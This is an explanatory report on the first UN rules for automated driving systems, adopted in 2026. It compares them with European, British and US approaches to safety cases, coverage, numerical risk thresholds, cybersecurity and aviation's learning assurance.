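On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. The rules don't cover driver assistance, in which a person supervises the car throughout. Governments voted on the rules twice, under two treaties with partly different members.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
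|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | Most of Europe, Japan, Britain | United States, Canada, China |
| Effect | Members that apply it accept each other's approvals | Each member decides how to use it in its own law |
| Date | In force about 30 January 2027, unless too many members object | Established in June 2026, with no common date for national laws |

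Regulation 185 will enter into force in January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members object. The legal notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so (United Nations, 2026). The news agency AFP counted 62 members, so 13 objections would block the regulation. The members who voted in June were unanimous. An official quoted by AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Herald, also expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from the vote, but it may have confused the date of entry into force with that of the notice, which went out five weeks after the vote.

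The global technical regulation has no equivalent date because it takes effect in a country only when that country puts it into national law. The treaty's executive committee established the regulation at the June session, as reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). China's delegate said that China's own regulation would follow the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

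Both texts place four main duties on the manufacturer:

- write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- run a safety management system, with audits, from development until the cars leave service;
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible;
- monitor the cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

The cars also have to record safety-relevant data, which could help an investigator to establish what the software detected before a crash.

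Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely on these duties more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). Some performance requirements are worded as absolutes, such as one quoted by Sidley that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No finite test can prove that, so in practice the authority has to judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable.

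### Coverage becomes a legal requirement

Regulation 185 comes closest to this field's metrics in its requirements on coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* reproduces several relevant paragraphs. In the safety case, the manufacturer must explain how it selected its test scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Coverage can refer to the scenarios tested or to the abilities the car demonstrated in them.

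A manufacturer could therefore submit the 16 pairwise tests described earlier and claim to have met a target of 100 percent. The authority would have to decide whether the five factors in those tests are enough. An assessor can object that a factor is missing, such as umbrellas, but the quoted paragraphs don't list the factors that every manufacturer must include, so the decision will depend largely on the assessor's experience.

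Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims in its summary that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence". The paragraphs it quotes don't go that far, and road testing is one of the three required kinds of test. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, namely that a large mileage is weak evidence under these rules if it has no documented link to scenarios.

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this standard as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no single approach would count as better than the others. Their choice could affect whether a collision counts as avoidable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A careful driver who reacts in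 one second needs about 28 metres to stop, so a manufacturer who simulates that driver could argue that the collision was unavoidable. The automated car in the earlier examples reacts in half a second and needs only 21 metres, so it should have stopped if judged against its own abilities.

Drafters already know of weaknesses in Regulation 185. Britain has listed requirements that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The semantic gap also appears in a legal definition. The drafting group had to consider whether "other road users" should include animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

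GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments plan at least two rounds of amendments to the UN regulations on automated driving systems, with final drafts due by January 2029. One subject will be systems in which a single network does all the driving. Japan has proposed reviewing whether these systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace and to reproduce after an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning, not the definitive validation of the technology.

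### Europe's indicative number and Britain's principles

The European Union set its own rules four years earlier in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers type approval of the driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Like the UN rules, they require a safety management system, tests across traffic scenarios, checks on simulation tools and reports from vehicles in use. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a later guide by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), covers testing and the operational design domain.

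The 2022 text also gave an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers could use other measures if they could show an absence of unreasonable risk. By the failure-free rule, supporting the 10⁻⁷ criterion with 95 percent confidence takes 30 million hours without a death, or about 3.4 years for a thousand vehicles running day and night.

A rate per hour also favours slow vehicles. At an average of 10 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 100 million miles, close to the rate for American drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 60 mph it is one death in 600 million miles, so a motorway car would have to be more than six times as safe per mile as the average American driver. A regulator setting a binding limit would have to choose whether to define it per hour, per mile or per journey, and each choice would suit a different kind of service.

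*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) criticises the European regulation on broader grounds. Eriksson argues that regulators have responded to the opacity of these systems by limiting where vehicles may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of its components, and moving much of the checking to public roads after approval. In his view, this approach never resolves the uncertainty before approval and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

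The description is largely fair. No manufacturer can drive a car for 30 million hours before selling it, so some uncertainty about deaths will remain at launch whatever the law requires. Approval is still useful, because an authority can reject a car that fails in ordinary scenarios and can allow a small fleet before a large one. Eriksson's criticism is stronger on consent, because a pedestrian at a crossing has not agreed to take part and gets no benefit from the ride.

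When an authority tests whole vehicles, it may never see a score for the vision component of a car that passes its scenarios. This avoids giving credit for irrelevant certificates of pixel-level robustness, but it could also hide a camera that performs badly whenever the lidar isn't there to compensate.

Britain has chosen to describe good driving instead of setting a target rate. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark and requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles. The draft statement covers how the car behaves and contains no numerical targets. An assessor can apply such principles to a single journey, for example by criticising a car that passes a cyclist too closely, without knowing its failure rate. But a hundred well-driven journeys reveal almost nothing about whether a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000.

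### Should the law set a number?

The best argument for a numerical threshold is consistency. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply Regulation 185 accept each other's approvals. If one authority regards 70 percent coverage as reasonable and another requires 100 percent, a manufacturer can apply to the lenient one and then sell the car in both countries. A common threshold would limit this. It would also give smaller companies a clear target and let the public see how much risk the regulator had accepted on their behalf.

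That last point may explain some of the reluctance to set one. AFP cites an International Energy Agency forecast of between 700,000 and 3 million driverless taxis by 2035. If each ran for ten hours a day and exactly met the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would be involved in roughly 260 to 1,100 deaths a year. Human drivers covering the same distance might well cause more, but a minister would still find the number hard to announce. But the deaths would occur whether or not the number was published, and a phrase such as "no unreasonable risk" doesn't tell the public how much risk the regulator considers reasonable.

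Opponents of thresholds have a strong practical argument: nobody can demonstrate the most important numbers before the car goes on sale. A regulator could set an easier number, but manufacturers would then work towards that instead. Suppose the law required a certificate against small pixel changes on 60 percent of test images. The quickest way to comply might be adversarial training, which made the small robot's traffic sign detector much less accurate. The law would then have made the car worse at reading signs to protect it from a kind of attack that nobody carries out with stickers or posters.

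A threshold for a component also does not account for the rest of the car, such as whether it has a separate radar braking system. Approving driving systems separately from vehicles would spare suppliers repeated assessments, but Britain's approval agency has raised the related concern that authorities would struggle to divide the requirements between supplier and manufacturer, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

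Numerical tests work for narrower functions. UN experts on automatic emergency braking met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed that night tests with pedestrians are a priority. They discussed lighting, scenarios and dummy design, and aim to have the new requirements in force in September 2028. An engineer can repeat such a test anywhere and get much the same result. The test is useful as a minimum, but it is a poor substitute for broad coverage because manufacturers know the dummy in advance, and a detector that always finds it may still miss a person with an umbrella.

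A threshold is easier to apply after launch, when crashes can be counted. Private driverless taxi fleets in China and the United States had reached 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2025, according to the same AFP report. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would be expected to have about 4 fatal crashes and 308 crashes with reported injuries at the American rates. A doubling of injury crashes would be clear within months, but a doubling of deaths could take years to detect.

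The European Commission is studying earlier warnings, such as near misses. Its researchers tested some indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash and a stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the distance to the vehicle in front rates the crash as more dangerous 88.3 percent of the time, and time to collision does so 83.2 percent of the time. Because crashes are rare, an alarm based on that distance would still go off mostly in normal driving. It would also miss some failures of vision, since a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian won't record a short distance to her.

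A binding limit on injuries in service looks workable, but it seems too early to require a minimum robustness score. Regulators could still standardise how manufacturers report robustness, by having them state in full the perturbation set, the attacks and how they chose the test images.

### Self-certification and defects in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, so they usually consist of tests with measurable results. Sidley notes that no federal regulation yet sets such standards for automated driving. The UN's more flexible approach fits badly with this tradition. Although US delegates supported the UN text, Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it into its own regulations.

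The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, asked for public comments on the UN draft before the vote. NHTSA (2026) said that the American position could relate to future domestic action. In July 2026 the agency began to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The proposed topics include safety cases and testing, and the comment period runs until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand the agency's authority and replace the states' varying rules.

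NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they are sold, so it depends heavily on information about what happens afterward. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew this requirement for three years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information. Shorter reports may be adequate for counting crashes, but if they omit details about light and weather, they will be less useful for finding out why a detector missed a pedestrian.

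When reports or complaints suggest a pattern, the agency can open a preliminary evaluation, move to a more detailed engineering analysis, and finally press for a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners and repair it for free. The repair may only require a software update.

In October 2024, for example, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver assistance system, which relies on cameras, in about 2.4 million cars. It did so after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. Investigators asked whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

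Four crashes can't establish a failure rate, since nobody outside the company knows how many miles the cars drove in similar conditions. To open the inquiry, the investigators needed only a plausible triggering condition that several crashes had in common. Engineers work in a similar way under ISO 21448, but they can look for the condition in a simulator before launch, while a defect investigation normally begins after people have been hurt.

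Self-certification lets companies introduce improvements without waiting for official approval, so a fleet that is safer than human drivers can prevent injuries sooner. But it relies more on the regulator's ability to notice problems. Type approval provides an earlier check, but if the authority mostly reads documents the manufacturer wrote, the two systems may differ less in practice than in law.

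### When the failure is an attack

Safety rules mostly concern accidents, and separate security rules cover deliberate attacks. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to run a cyber security management system and to assess the threats to each vehicle type. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers can do this. They rate how much harm an attack could cause and how feasible it is, based on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. They don't have to estimate how often attacks will happen, which was the unknown that made the failure calculations so uncertain.

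A poster that makes a car ignore people at a crossing could cause severe harm. The attack's feasibility is rated low if an attacker needs a copy of the manufacturer's network and months of work. That rating has to rise once somebody publishes a pattern that works, because anyone with a printer can then use it.

Security rules may not cover adversarial posters or stickers. UN Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Hacking the camera clearly falls within this definition, but it is debatable whether putting stickers on a stop sign does, because the attacker never touches the car. UN experts approved a further clarification of the regulation's scope in September 2026, but manufacturers would be unwise to rely on a narrow reading that excludes such attacks.

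ISO 21448 excludes security threats, so which standard covers an altered road sign can depend on why someone altered it. If a teenager decorates a sign with stickers and the detector fails, safety engineers are responsible for the failure. The security team is responsible if an attacker places similar stickers to fool the detector, even though the detector receives much the same image. Each team could assume that the other has tested such signs, so a manufacturer needs one list of altered signs that both teams use.

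The rules also conflict over updates. After an attack becomes public, the security team will want to retrain the detector and send the new version to every car within days. But the retrained detector would first need new safety tests, which could take much longer. Lowering the speed limit near crossings would be a faster temporary measure, because it leaves the tested detector unchanged.

The Netherlands has proposed reducing such delays with an AI management system, which would regulate how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. Authorities then wouldn't need special tests for each AI product or have to reapprove every updated model. This would speed up security fixes. But after each retraining, the evidence about the old network no longer applies, and the authority would have to trust the company's process instead. The proposal would be more convincing if it required every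 retrained detector to pass a fixed set of safety tests before release.

### How aviation differs

Aviation regulators already combine a numerical target with a software development process. The target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour applies to the aircraft's systems, while the developers of their software follow DO-178C. ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for cars, though aviation authorities in both the United States and Europe examine the evidence before an aircraft enters service.

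Like ISO 26262, DO-178C fits learned components poorly, because no line of a neural network's code corresponds to the requirement to recognise a runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore been developing guidance on "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the data, the training and the trained model. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In late 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation.

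SAE, an American engineering society, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have jointly worked on a matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It covers developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning, and the initial work focuses on models that are fully trained before they enter service. Like DO-178C, it describes a process, so a developer would still have to show that a robustness measure matters for the intended function.

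Aviation can also begin with easier problems, such as the small collision-advice networks described earlier, which verifiers can already handle. A camera that looks for a runway is harder to verify, but pilots know which runway they are approaching, its position is on a chart, and other instruments can check the result. If the camera and the instruments disagree, the crew can usually climb away and try again, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian 40 metres ahead has less than three seconds before it reaches her.
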